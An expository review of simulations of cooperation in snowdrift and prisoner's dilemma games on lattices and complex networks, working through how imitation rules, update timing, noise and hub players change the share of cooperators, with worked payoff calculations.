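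Tomassini and colleagues used a population a quarter the size of Hauert and Doebeli's, but describe the results as qualitatively similar. Population size matters most where doves are scarce, because chance can remove the last few and imitation can't bring them back. The exact value of r at which doves disappear may therefore differ somewhat in a larger population.

Tomassini and colleagues chose small-world networks because social networks also combine high clustering with short paths between players. They warn that these networks are still poor models of society, since they lack its communities and don't change over time. Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi (2009) later reported, in *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game*, that real social networks and more realistic models of them raised cooperation in this game under some conditions where lattices had not, because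 cooperators formed tight clusters.

### The replicator rule

Under the replicator rule, spatial structure lowered the share of doves over most of the range of r, with either update timing. This confirmed the 2004 result and extended it to small-world networks. Even the random graph had more hawks than a well-mixed population would. On the lattice and the small-world networks, doves disappeared once r reached about 0.8, but some survived on the random graph.

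The curve for the random graph was close to an approximate calculation that Hauert and Doebeli published for the lattice. Their method tracks pairs of neighbours but not larger groups. It works better on a random graph, where a player's neighbours are rarely linked to each other.

At very low r, the replicator rule helps doves instead. A lone hawk has eight dove neighbours and earns 8(1 + r), so it soon converts one of them. Each of the two hawks then has only seven dove neighbours and earns 7(1 + r). Even a dove next to both hawks earns 6 + 2(1 - r) = 8 - 2r, which is more than either hawk earns if r is below 1/9. The pair therefore tends to shrink back to a single hawk.

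With synchronous updating, both hawks in a pair sometimes turn into doves in the same round, so hawks eventually die out, whereas with asynchronous updating one hawk always remains. It forms a new pair, in which the new hawk may be the one that survives, so hawks wander across the network. When two groups collide, they merge and shrink again, until only a few hawks are left. At r = 0 a lone hawk earns as much as the doves around it, so isolated hawks stay where they are, which is why the curves show slightly fewer doves at r = 0 than just above it.

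### Proportional updating

Under proportional updating, the lattice and the small-world networks had more doves than the random graph at low r and fewer at high r. Tomassini and colleagues summarise this as structure favouring whichever strategy is already in the majority on the random graph. The pattern was stronger with asynchronous updating, which also produced more doves overall.

They explain the effect of timing by what happens after one player copies another. If hawk y copies dove x, the two doves help each other, and x earns r more. If dove y copies hawk x, x loses a victim and earns 1 + r less. With asynchronous updating, x is still a dove right after y copies it, so both benefit. With synchronous updating, x may become a hawk in the same round, leaving y with a partner that no longer cooperates.

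The size of these effects depends on the constant that Tomassini and colleagues added to avoid negative payoffs. This constant puts all average payoffs between 1 + r and 2 + 2r on the common scale, so the most successful player in a neighbourhood is never more than twice as likely to be copied as the least successful. Without it, a hawk surrounded by hawks would earn 0 and nobody would copy it. The simulations therefore tested a rather weak form of proportional updating.

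### Best-takes-over

Among the three rules, network structure clearly favoured doves only under best-takes-over, and Tomassini and colleagues claim this only for synchronous updating. Under best-takes-over, the share of doves changed in jumps as r increased, because the rule depends only on the order of payoffs.

The result agreed with Killingback and Doebeli's 1996 paper. Tomassini and colleagues also point out that Hauert and Doebeli had found the same thing in 2004, but reported it only in the supplementary material. The 2004 paper seemed to contradict the 1996 one, but its supplement already contained evidence that the copying rule could reverse the effect.

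On the small-world networks, cooperation was usually closer to its level on the lattice than on the random graph. Roca and colleagues later replaced links on a Moore lattice with a probability of 0.01, while keeping eight neighbours for every player. Under each of four rules, they got almost the same outcomes as on the original lattice across all four quarters of the S-T plane. Clustering, which these networks share with the lattice, therefore seems to determine the final level of cooperation, while the shortcuts mainly help the population reach it sooner.

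### A pair of doves among hawks

Tomassini and colleagues examined what happens to two neighbouring doves to explain why, under the replicator rule, doves die out on the lattice but not on the random graph. At r = 0.8, a well-mixed population would have 20% doves, or about two in a group of nine players. Snapshots on EvoLudo also show that doves near extinction tend to live in small, isolated groups. The researchers therefore start with two linked doves whose other neighbours are all hawks, and assume that these hawks touch no doves outside the pair, which gives the pair its best chance of surviving.

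| Player | Dove neighbours | Total payoff | At r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove in the pair | 1 | 1 + 7(1 - r) = 8 - 7r | 2.4 |
| Hawk next to one of the doves | 1 | 1 + r | 1.8 |
| Hawk next to both doves | 2 | 2 + 2r | 3.6 |

Each dove in a pair earns more than a hawk that touches only one of them if r is below 7/8, and less than a hawk that touches both if r is above 2/3. Between these values, the pair can convert the hawks that touch one dove, but the hawks that touch both can convert the pair. The outcome depends on how many hawks of each kind there are.

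On the Moore lattice, two doves side by side share four neighbours, and two that touch diagonally share two. Tomassini and colleagues use the average of three, so each dove has three hawk neighbours in common with the other dove and four of its own. Suppose updating is asynchronous and every player is equally likely to update next.

- For the pair to gain a dove, one of the four unshared hawks must update, pick the dove out of its eight neighbours and copy it. The chance is proportional to 4 × (1/8) × [(8 - 7r) - (1 + r)] = (4/8)(7 - 8r).
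- For the pair to lose a dove, the dove must update, pick one of the three shared hawks and copy it. The chance is proportional to (3/8) × [(2 + 2r) - (8 - 7r)] = (3/8)(9r - 6).

Losing a dove is more likely than gaining one if 3(9r - 6) > 4(7 - 8r), or r > 46/59 ≈ 0.78. At r = 0.8, a dove that updates becomes a hawk with probability 1/32, while the four unshared hawks together produce a new dove with probability only 1/48.

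A loss at this point usually eliminates the doves, because a lone dove can't spread when r is above 7/9 (also about 0.78) and sooner or later copies a hawk. Both limits agree with the simulations, in which doves disappeared at about r = 0.8.

The paper gives a limit of 0.775 for synchronous updating, but the printed formula omits a division by 8. Restoring it gives a limit of 0.779, so update timing makes almost no difference here.

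The random graph has hardly any clustering, so the two doves almost never share a hawk neighbor. Each surrounding hawk earns 1 + r, which is no more than the doves earn as long as r is below 7/8. The pair can't shrink and may grow, so doves can survive at values of r where they die out on the lattice.

The same steps give a limit for any clustering coefficient Γ. With eight neighbours each, a pair shares 7Γ of them on average, and the limit becomes

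r = (7 - Γ)/(8 + Γ).

The limit is 46/59 for the lattice, where Γ = 3/7, and 7/8 when there is no clustering. On a small-world network, a triangle remains only if none of its three links is replaced, so Γ is roughly (3/7)(1 - p)³. This gives a limit of 0.78 for p = 0.01, 0.79 for p = 0.05 and 0.80 for p = 0.1. Replacing a tenth of the links therefore barely improves the pair's chances, which agrees with the simulations.

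Tomassini and colleagues present the calculation as a qualitative explanation. Its precision is limited because it covers only the first change to the pair and averages over two arrangements with different limits, 3/4 for doves side by side and 47/58 (about 0.81) for doves that touch diagonally.

The figure of 7/8 also depends on everyone on the random graph having exactly eight neighbours. At r = 0.8, a dove in the pair averages 2.4/8 = 0.3 per game. A hawk with only five neighbours, one of them a dove, averages 1.8/5 = 0.36, so the dove may copy the hawk even though the two share no neighbours. About a fifth of the players on the random graph have five neighbours or fewer. Pairs of doves are therefore less safe there than calculated, though still safer than on the lattice.

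The calculation doesn't carry over to best-takes-over, where what happens to a pair of doves can depend entirely on its direction. With synchronous updating on the lattice at r = 0.7, a dove in the pair earns 3.1, a hawk next to both doves 3.4 and a hawk next to one dove 1.7. If the doves are side by side, every player near them either is a hawk earning 3.4 or has one as a neighbour, so everyone is a hawk after one round.

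If the doves touch diagonally, they also become hawks. But the hawk at each far end of the diagonal has no neighbour that earns 3.4, so it copies the dove next to it. This leaves two separate doves, and in the next round each spreads to all eight of its neighbours, as a single dove would have done from the start.

### The first hundred steps at r = 0.7

Tomassini and colleagues also tracked the share of doves over time at r = 0.7 on the lattice, the random graph and the small-world network with p = 0.05. Under the replicator rule and proportional updating, the average share fell steadily from 50% and then levelled off. A fall is expected even without structure, because the well-mixed equilibrium at r = 0.7 has only 30% doves.

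Under best-takes-over, the share of doves dropped suddenly at the start, rose again, and then fluctuated by smaller and smaller amounts. This pattern appeared on all three networks and was much stronger with synchronous updating. The early drop was deeper on the lattice and the small-world network, but later fluctuations stayed larger on the random graph. Doves did not die out in any run at this value of r.

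The payoffs on the lattice explain the sharp drop. At r = 0.7, a hawk with five dove neighbours earns 5 × 1.7 = 8.5, while a dove can earn at most 8, so every player with such a hawk in its neighbourhood plays hawk in the next round. When half the players are hawks, placed at random, 36% of hawks have at least five dove neighbours. If the nine sites of a neighbourhood are treated as independent, about five in six neighbourhoods contain at least one of these hawks, so most doves disappear in a single round.

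The hawks then have few doves left to exploit. At this value of r, both lone doves and blocks of doves can spread, so the surviving doves start to recover. Once doves are common again, large blocks of hawks can grow at their corners, and the two strategies keep taking sites from each other.

The fluctuations in the total probably shrink because distant parts of the lattice stop changing in sync, so gains in one place offset losses in another. On the random graph, every player is only a few links from every other, which may keep the population synchronized for longer.

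Cooperation also falls early in the prisoner's dilemma, but recovers less reliably. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, by Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, plots 40 runs under the same rule on scale-free networks, with T = 1.8 and S = 0. Cooperation fell at the start of every run and never recovered in about a fifth of them.

### Three meanings of "no clear evolutionary trend"

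Tomassini and colleagues call the best-takes-over rule "noisy". They don't use the phrase "no clear evolutionary trend" for its results, and that phrase could mean that structure has no consistent effect on cooperation, that cooperation doesn't change smoothly with r, or that the share of cooperators doesn't move steadily over time. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

The effect of network structure on cooperation varies mainly between imitation rules. Structure mostly lowered cooperation under the replicator rule, raised or lowered it depending on r under proportional updating, and raised it under synchronous best-takes-over. The effect is fairly consistent within best-takes-over. The main exception is when r is above about 0.7, where Roca and colleagues found that the lattice lowered cooperation.

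Tomassini and colleagues tested only the snowdrift game. Later simulations by Roca and colleagues showed that the prisoner's dilemma is equally sensitive to the imitation rule.

The data do support the second meaning, since cooperation under best-takes-over doesn't change smoothly with r. Tomassini and colleagues found jumps, and in the 2002 survey Hauert had seen cooperation form separate levels under this rule, while it varied almost continuously under proportional updating. The levels were more distinct with von Neumann neighbourhoods, where players have fewer possible payoffs.

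Cooperation can fall in jumps as r increases, but in some simulations it also rose. Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and innovative elements of strategy adoption rules expand cooperative network topologies*, repeated much of the 2006 study with synchronous updating and 100 runs per setting. Their results were very similar, and on the unaltered lattice the share of doves under best-takes-over did not fall consistently as r increased. They attribute this to the lattice's extreme sensitivity to starting conditions and copying rules.

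Ties are another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues set C = 1 and varied G in steps of 0.1, so most of their games on the Moore lattice used values of r at which ties can occur. Computers store most of these decimals inexactly, so rounding errors may break what should be a tie.

Roca and colleagues show that a single payoff tie can noticeably change the level of cooperation. In the game with S = 0, cooperation at exactly T = 1.4 differed from its values at 1.3999 and 1.4001. At T = 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7, the same as a cooperator with seven. They also found that cooperation under best-takes-over rises and falls across the S-T plane, as different local patterns gain the advantage. Part of the irregularity therefore comes from the rule itself and would remain even if every simulation avoided ties.

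The third meaning, no steady movement over time, fits only the early part of a run. At r = 0.7, the share of doves fell, recovered and fluctuated during the first hundred steps, but the fluctuations were already shrinking. The overall share can stay stable while some players keep switching to dove and others to hawk. Tomassini and colleagues describe the time course only at this value of r, where defection predominates, so it may differ when r is low.

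## The effects of timing, noise and unequal numbers of neighbours

Most of the results on best-takes-over so far assume that all players update at once, never depart from the rule, and have about the same number of neighbours. When researchers relaxed these assumptions, cooperation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the effect was not always the same in the two games.

### Updating one player at a time

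Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that players in nature don't all update at the same time. They repeated Nowak and May's simulation of a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators. With synchronous updating, they got the same symmetrical figure. When they let at most one player update at a time, everyone defected within about a hundred generations. The same happened whenever the starting pattern contained at least one defector.

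The payoffs at a border may explain why. Nowak and May's patterns keep shifting when b is between 1.8 and 2. In that range, a cooperator on a straight border earns 6, counting the game against itself, and a defector there earns 3b, which is less than 6. If all the border defectors update together, they all become cooperators and the border advances.

If only one of these defectors updates and becomes a cooperator, the defectors beside it then have four cooperating neighbours and earn 4b, which is at least 7.2. The best-paid cooperators next to them earn 7, so these defectors keep defecting, and the new cooperator copies one of them at its next update. Meanwhile, defectors still spread from the corners of their blocks, where each earns more than any cooperator can.

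When b is below 1.75, 4b is less than 7 and cooperators can advance one at a time, so Huberman and Glance's result need not hold for weaker temptations. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that their essential results also hold in continuous time. They found that these results also hold when the sites are scattered at random in two or three dimensions and when the highest earner does not always win.

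Their companion paper, *More Spatial Games*, reports that a strategy with the higher average payoff can still decline steadily to extinction. This can happen because players change strategy only where cooperators and defectors meet, and payoffs there can differ from the average.

Roca and colleagues later compared the two timings across the S-T plane on a Moore lattice. Under the replicator rule, timing made almost no difference to the final level of cooperation or the path to it. Under best-takes-over, timing mattered mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. They place Huberman and Glance's game in this region, although with S = 0 it lies on the edge.

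The border calculation also shows why the snowdrift game is more sensitive. The table gives the values of r below which a defector at the border switches to cooperation, on a Moore lattice without self-interaction. As before, m is the number of cooperating neighbours the defector has, and n is the number that the cooperator with the highest payoff next to the defector has.

| Border | n | m | Snowdrift | Prisoner's dilemma |
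|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5 | 3 | r < 5/6 | r < 1/3 |
| One cooperator ahead, defector beside it | 6 | 4 | r < 2/3 | r < 1/3 |
| Defector in a gap between two cooperators ahead | 7 | 5 | r < 1/2 | r < 1/3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, only the difference n - m matters, and it is 2 in every row. So a border that advances when all players move together also advances when they move one at a time. In the snowdrift game, the limit falls as the border becomes uneven. For r between 2/3 and 5/6 (T between 5/3 and 11/6, S between 1/6 and 1/3), a straight border can advance only if the defectors switch together. Roca and colleagues found that timing matters in this range.

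Huberman and Glance also tried an intermediate arrangement, in which players updated one at a time but used out-of-date scores. More cooperation survived when the delay was longer. A delay probably restores part of the effect of synchronous updating, since neighbours who update at different times can still respond to the same earlier scores.

Timing can reverse the effect of a lattice on cooperation if players use mixed strategies. In the snowdrift populations shown on EvoLudo, each player cooperates with its own probability. With synchronous updating, the average probability on the lattice was about 10%, while the same payoffs give 30% in a well-mixed population. With asynchronous updating, the lattice raised cooperation.

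### Mixing best-takes-over with a weaker rule

Always finding and copying the best neighbour is demanding, so players may sometimes fail to do it. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) models this by having each player use the replicator rule with probability ρ at every update, and best-takes-over otherwise. In many games, this mixture produced more cooperation than either rule alone.

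The main example is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 and S = -0.7, played by 10,000 players on a Moore lattice. Everyone ended up defecting under each rule alone, but almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of ρ.

In this game, a straight border can't move under best-takes-over. A border cooperator earns 5 - 3 × 0.7 = 2.9 and a border defector earns 3.3, so the defectors don't switch. The border cooperators don't switch either, because the cooperators behind them earn 8. Under the replicator rule, the border changes very slowly, because a border cooperator becomes a defector with probability 3/8 × 0.4/14.4, or about 0.01, per round.

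When players mix the rules, the border can advance as follows:

1. A border cooperator happens to use the replicator rule and copies a defector, which leaves a notch in the border.
2. Before it switches back, a defector near the notch also uses the replicator rule and copies a cooperator farther along. One cooperator now stands ahead of the border.
3. The defector on the far side of this cooperator has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.4. A border cooperator next to it has six and earns 6 - 2 × 0.7 = 4.6. Under best-takes-over, the defector switches with certainty, and the next defector along the border can then do the same.

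The replicator rule creates rare irregularities, and best-takes-over quickly extends them along the border. The replicator rule must produce two unlikely steps to start this process, so the chance of it starting is proportional to ρ². When ρ is very small, the population takes extremely long to settle. When ρ is 1, no player follows best-takes-over, so the irregularities don't spread fast enough.

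The third step requires 4T < 6 + 2S, the same condition that lets cooperators advance one at a time. This condition is easier to meet than the straight-border condition, T < S + 5/3, only if T is below 4/3 and S is below -1/3. In these prisoner's dilemmas, a cooperator loses a lot to a defector, but the temptation to defect is small. Games with S = -r never fall in this region, so a study confined to them would probably not have shown the effect.

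An uneven border can also help defectors. A defector in a notch can have six cooperating neighbours and earn 6T, which exceeds the 8 earned by a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours when T is above 4/3. Under best-takes-over, the cooperators around the defector then copy it, and defection can spread. On the common scale, T = 4/3 corresponds to r = 1/3 in both games.

Roca and colleagues found the same effect even when the second rule was to copy a random neighbour regardless of payoff, provided players used it rarely. The effect appeared with both synchronous and asynchronous updating. In the prisoner's dilemma, synchronous updating gave a peak at one value of ρ, while asynchronous updating gave a plateau over a wide range.

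On scale-free networks, the mixture increased cooperation most in the snowdrift game, where it was almost complete over a large range of ρ. Timing affected the prisoner's dilemma much more on these networks than on lattices, especially when ρ was small.

Noise does not always help cooperation. In earlier work that Roca and colleagues cite, players chose among their neighbours with probabilities weighted by payoff, and cooperation fell steadily as this rule moved away from best-takes-over. In the mixture, most decisions still follow best-takes-over exactly, so an irregularity that helps cooperation can spread before random copying removes it.

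### Ties, empty sites and movement

When neighbouring cooperators and defectors earn exactly the same payoff, all change can stop, even under a random copying rule. Laird, Goyal and Yazdani (2013) studied these "standoffs" in both games. A simple example is a lattice with von Neumann neighbourhoods and alternating rows of cooperators and defectors. Each player has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, so in the snowdrift game at r = 0.5 a cooperator earns 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 and a defector earns 2 × 1.5 = 3.

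Under the replicator rule, no player changes strategy, because all players earn the same. Under the Fermi rule, each player changes with probability 1/4, since half of its neighbours use the other strategy and it copies an equal earner half the time. Under best-takes-over, the pattern lasts if players keep their strategy in a tie, but it breaks up if they choose among the top earners at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators in these rows earn 2 - 2r and defectors earn 2 + 2r, so their payoffs are never equal for positive r.

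Noise can also come from the lattice rather than the copying rule. In *Spatial social dilemmas*, Vainstein and Arenzon (2014) left some sites empty and let players move at random, while players updated their strategies synchronously by best-takes-over. They studied both games on 100 × 100 lattices with von Neumann neighbourhoods.

On a full lattice at T = 1.4, more cooperators survived than in a well-mixed population when S was between 0 and about 0.24, and fewer when S was higher. Raising S can give cooperators an advantage over some defectors but produce patterns that are worse for cooperation overall. When S rose from 0.5 to 0.65, the only change in the order of payoffs was that a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour now earned more than a defector with two, yet there were far fewer cooperators.

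Empty sites can protect cooperators by separating them from defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma close to S = 0, cooperation was highest when only a small share of the sites was empty. In snowdrift games with high S, it was highest at intermediate densities. With half or 70% of the sites occupied, cooperation could exceed the well-mixed level at values of S where it fell below that level on a full lattice.

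On very sparse lattices, many groups are so isolated that neither strategy can reach them from outside, so the outcome in each depends on the strategies its members started with. Some cooperators therefore survive in games where none would survive on a full lattice, but their survival is little evidence of whether cooperation can spread.

When players could also move, the order of events mattered. In each round, each player picked a neighbouring site at random and, if it was empty, moved there with some probability. If players played, copied and then moved, cooperation benefited in many more snowdrift games than prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survived only at high densities, because those that wandered away from a cluster tended to become defectors.

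If players moved after playing but before copying, cooperators dominated in most of the games. In one case, T was 1.4, S was 0, and players always moved if the chosen site was empty. Everyone then cooperated when between about 18% and 73% of the sites were occupied.

The reason is that players carry their payoffs with them when they move. A cooperator that has just played with another cooperator brings a payoff of 1 to its new site. If it meets a defector that had no cooperating neighbours and earned 0, the defector copies it. Similarly, a cooperator that earned 0 copies a defector that arrives after exploiting another cooperator. Below 18% occupancy, these encounters on balance favour defection. Above 73%, the lattice is so crowded that defectors can invade much as they do on a full one.

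### Hubs and cascades of defection

On scale-free networks, a few players, the hubs, have many more neighbours than the rest. In *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005), Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the snowdrift game and a prisoner's dilemma with S = 0 on such networks. Their 10,000 players used the replicator rule with total payoffs and updated synchronously. In both games, cooperation stayed high over the whole range of payoffs they tried, unlike on lattices under the same kind of rule.

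Hubs earn more because they play more games, so their neighbours tend to copy them. Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, in a snowdrift game with r = 0.5. The hub earns 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.5 = 75 by cooperating and 50 × 1.5 = 75 by defecting. As neighbours copy a defecting hub, it has fewer cooperators to exploit and its payoff falls towards 0. As neighbours copy a cooperating hub, its payoff rises towards 100, which makes others even more likely to copy it.

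In the prisoner's dilemma with S = -0.5, the same cooperating hub would earn only 25. With S = 0 it would earn 50, still far more than a player with a few neighbours would earn. According to Roca and colleagues, unequal numbers of neighbours help cooperation mainly in the snowdrift game because a cooperator gains from every neighbour only if S is positive.

The comparison covered three networks with eight neighbours per player on average: one in which everyone had exactly eight, an ordinary random graph, and a scale-free network. In the snowdrift game, cooperation increased as the numbers of neighbours became more unequal, under both the replicator rule and best-takes-over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect was smaller and depended on the rule. Under best-takes-over, cooperation seemed to be highest on the ordinary random graph, where the numbers of neighbours are moderately unequal.

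Tomassini and colleagues repeated Santos and Pacheco's simulations and confirmed their results for the replicator rule. Under synchronous best-takes-over, cooperation was also high at first sight, but it dropped markedly at high b and high r, and runs with the same payoffs ended very differently. In the prisoner's dilemma at b = 1.8, for example, cooperation fell early and never recovered in about a fifth of the runs. Under the replicator rule, cooperation also fell early but tended to rise again, sometimes only very late in the run.

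A single hub can cause such a collapse. At b = 1.8, a defecting hub with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 90. Under synchronous best-takes-over, all 50 copy it in the next round, except any linked to a richer player. The new defectors may then exploit their own neighbours, and defection can spread through the network before the hub's loss of income has any effect.

With asynchronous updating, the neighbours copy the hub one by one. Each copy lowers the hub's payoff by 1.8, so the hub becomes less attractive before everyone has copied it. Tomassini and colleagues found that asynchronous updating raised cooperation under best-takes-over in both games and made the runs much more alike. Timing made little difference under the replicator rule, where the copying itself is random.

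Asynchronous updating thus has the opposite effect here from the one Huberman and Glance found. Simultaneous moves helped cooperators advance on their lattice by keeping the border straight, but around a hub they help a defector, because it can convert all its neighbours while its payoff is still high.

Tomassini and colleagues also disturbed settled populations by switching a few players from the majority strategy to the other one, then gave them 6,000 steps to recover. Switching random players had no lasting effect, but switching one to five cooperating hubs to defection could make defection spread widely. Under the replicator rule, about a sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs and a third of the snowdrift runs did not recover. Under best-takes-over, about a tenth did not recover in each game. Cooperation was therefore no safer from such shocks in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's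 dilemma, although hubs normally favour cooperation in the snowdrift game.

### Total or average payoffs

Hubs have this influence only if playing more games brings a higher payoff. When Tomassini and colleagues replaced total payoffs with averages, cooperation in both games fell to about its level on lattices and random graphs, and disturbing the hubs no longer had any noticeable effect.

To study cases between total and average payoffs, they divided each player's total by k^d, where k is the number of neighbours, so that d = 0 gives the total and d = 1 the average. A hub that earns 1 from each of 100 neighbours has a payoff of 100 at d = 0, 10 at d = 0.5 and 1 at d = 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell steadily as d increased, at every value of b between 1 and 2.

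Wu, Xu and Wang, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, obtained a similar result for the prisoner's dilemma under best-takes-over with average payoffs. On a scale-free network, cooperation fell quickly as b increased and stayed low over much of the range. The trend was much the same on a random network where everyone had four neighbours, but cooperation fell in jumps there rather than smoothly. This difference is to be expected because unequal numbers of neighbours allow many more possible average payoffs and therefore many more thresholds.

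Ichinose and Sayama (2017), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, started with only defectors and let players occasionally change strategy at random. Total payoffs led to much more cooperation than average payoffs when players had a mean of four neighbours, but the difference shrank as the mean rose to 16.

Most of their simulations used S = 0. When they instead used T = b, R = 1 and S = -(b - 1), which is the prisoner's dilemma on the common scale with r = b - 1, cooperation survived only when r was about 0.1, even with total payoffs. The high levels of cooperation reported for the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks therefore depend partly on setting S = 0, which means that cooperators lose nothing to defectors.

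Total payoffs make sense if each link is a real opportunity to earn, while averages make more sense if players with many contacts meet each of them less often or if contacts take effort to maintain. With totals, adding a positive constant to every payoff favours players with more neighbours, which can strongly affect copying.

In Santos and Pacheco's version of the replicator rule, player i copies a better-paid neighbour j with probability

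(W_j - W_i)/(D k_max),

where W is the total payoff, D is the gap between the largest and smallest payoff in one game, and k_max is the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours. If the two players have k_i and k_j neighbours, adding a constant a to every payoff raises the expression by

a(k_j - k_i)/(D k_max).

Suppose b = 1.8 and S = 0, so D = 1.8, and a player with four neighbours considers copying a hub with 20. Adding 1 to every payoff raises the probability of copying by 16/36, or 0.44, whatever the two players' strategies, and subtracting 1 lowers it by the same amount. Adding 5 makes the formula give a value above 1, so the player is certain to copy the hub.

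Tomassini and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs shifted in this way. Subtracting 1 lowered cooperation. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and widespread defection in others. This unpredictability is plausible if players copy hubs almost regardless of what the hubs do, since the result then depends on which strategy the main hubs happen to have early on.

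Best-takes-over has the same problem. If the constant is large enough, the highest earner in a neighbourhood is the player with the most neighbours. This dependence on the constant also means that the hawk-dove and snowdrift games, which give the same results on a lattice at equal r, can give different results on a scale-free network. Two hawks get a negative payoff, while two drivers who refuse to shovel get 0, so a hub surrounded by defectors does worse in the hawk-dove game. Averaging each player's payoff over its neighbours removes the difference.

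Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, removed the hubs' advantage in another way. Before each decision, the player and a randomly chosen neighbour each played one game with a random partner, and the player compared the two payoffs using the Fermi rule. In both games, cooperation was highest on networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours and lowest on scale-free networks, the reverse of Santos and Pacheco's result.

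They suggest that hubs meet too varied a set of partners to sustain cooperation, which leaves many other players linked to an uncooperative hub. Cooperation also fell in both games as the average number of neighbours k increased. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection abruptly replaced cooperation roughly where b/c fell below k - 1, which for four neighbours means r above 1/2. In the snowdrift game, cooperation declined gradually.

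Iyer and Killingback found that cooperation in the snowdrift game was higher overall on their networks, which included networks of scientific co-authors, Facebook users and internet systems, than in a well-mixed population. They conclude that the harm to cooperation that Hauert and Doebeli found is limited to lattices. That conclusion is too broad, because Roca and colleagues also found lower cooperation on random networks when players used the replicator rule and counted all their games.

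Copying in Iyer and Killingback's main simulations was also very noisy. With β = 1, a player copied a neighbour that had earned 1 more with probability 0.73, and one that had earned 1 less with probability 0.27. Iyer and Killingback got essentially the same results with a version of the replicator rule, so the different outcome is probably due more to judging players by a single game than to the Fermi formula itself.

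## Calculations for weak selection and for the spread of a few cooperators

Under best-takes-over, even a tiny difference in payoff determines whom a player copies. The opposite extreme is weak selection, where payoffs barely affect copying and most changes in strategy are random. Results for best-takes-over come mostly from simulations, but under weak selection a short calculation can show how much cooperation a network supports.

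### Copying almost at random

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, give each player a fitness of 1 - w + wW, where W is the player's payoff and w is the strength of selection. When w is close to 0, all players have nearly the same fitness. They compare four update rules. The first two are birth-death, in which a player's offspring replaces a random neighbour, and death-birth, in which neighbours compete for a dead player's site. Hauert simulated both in 2006, but with payoff instead of fitness. The third, which they call imitation, is proportional updating, also with fitness in place of payoff. The fourth, pairwise comparison, is the Fermi rule with a small β, and under weak selection it gives the same results as birth-death.

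The defector on a straight border in the earlier example plays a snowdrift game with r = 0.5. If it dies under the death-birth rule with w = 0.01, a cooperator fills its site with probability 0.386, compared with 3/8, or 0.375, if payoffs had no effect. Under best-takes-over, the defector becomes a cooperator with certainty.

### Pair approximation

In a well-mixed population, the share x of cooperators determines everyone's average payoff. On a network, payoffs also depend on how often cooperators are next to each other. Pair approximation tracks both x and the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. It ignores larger patterns by assuming that a player's strategy depends on its neighbour's strategy but not on those of the neighbour's other neighbours.

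Under weak selection, the overall share of cooperators changes slowly, but the local arrangement of cooperators and defectors settles quickly because players keep copying each other even when payoffs have no effect. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, derives this arrangement for players who each have k neighbours. The probability that a neighbour cooperates is exactly 1/(k - 1) higher for a cooperator than for a defector.

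When k = 8, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector have the same average number of cooperating neighbours, 1 + 6x. On average, the cooperator has 1 + 6x among its seven other neighbours, while the defector has 6x among its seven others, plus the cooperator itself.

In the snowdrift game, two such players earn the same if a share 1 - r of their neighbours cooperate. Under birth-death updating, where the competitors are neighbours, the population therefore settles where

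(1 + 6x)/8 = 1 - r.

At r = 0.3, this gives x = 0.77, compared with 0.7 in a well-mixed population. At r = 0.7, it gives x = 0.23, compared with 0.3. The network thus helps cooperation at r = 0.3 and harms it at r = 0.7.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator and the defector receive the same benefits from their 1 + 6x cooperating neighbours, but only the cooperator bears the cost, 8c. Cooperators therefore die out under birth-death updating, as they do without a network.

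### A changed payoff matrix

Ohtsuki and Nowak show that any game on such a network behaves like a game with different payoffs in a well-mixed population. With two strategies, the network adds an amount m to S and subtracts the same amount from T:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R | S + m |
| Defect | T - m | P |

The value of m depends on the update rule:

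- Birth-death: m = (R + S - T - P)/(k - 2)
- Death-birth: m = [(k + 1)R + S - T - (k + 1)P]/[(k + 1)(k - 2)]
- Imitation: m = [(k + 3)R + 3S - 3T - (k + 3)P]/[(k + 3)(k - 2)]

Cooperators gain from a high R because they are often next to each other, and they lose from a high T because it helps the defectors they compete with. R and T count equally under birth-death updating, but R counts k + 1 times as much as T under death-birth updating, because the players competing for an empty site are usually not neighbours.

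In the snowdrift game, m becomes (1 - 2r)/(k - 2) for birth-death and (k + 1 - 2r)/[(k + 1)(k - 2)] for death-birth. For imitation it is (k + 3 - 6r)/[(k + 3)(k - 2)]. Since S + T stays the same, the share of cooperators is simply 1 - r + m, or 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. With eight neighbours, the shares are as follows:

| r | Well-mixed | Birth-death or Fermi | Imitation | Death-birth |
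|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 77% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 23% | 40% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 18% | 23% |

These values agree with the limits that Ohtsuki and Nowak give in terms of b/c, which convert to r through r = 1/(2b/c - 1). Under birth-death updating, the network helps cooperators if b/c > 3/2 (r < 1/2). Everyone cooperates if b/c > (k + 1)/2 (r < 1/k), and nobody does if b/c < (2k - 1)/(2k - 2) (r > (k - 1)/k). Under death-birth updating, everyone cooperates if b/c > (k² + 1)/(2k + 2), which for eight neighbours means r < 0.16, and cooperators never disappear for r < 1.

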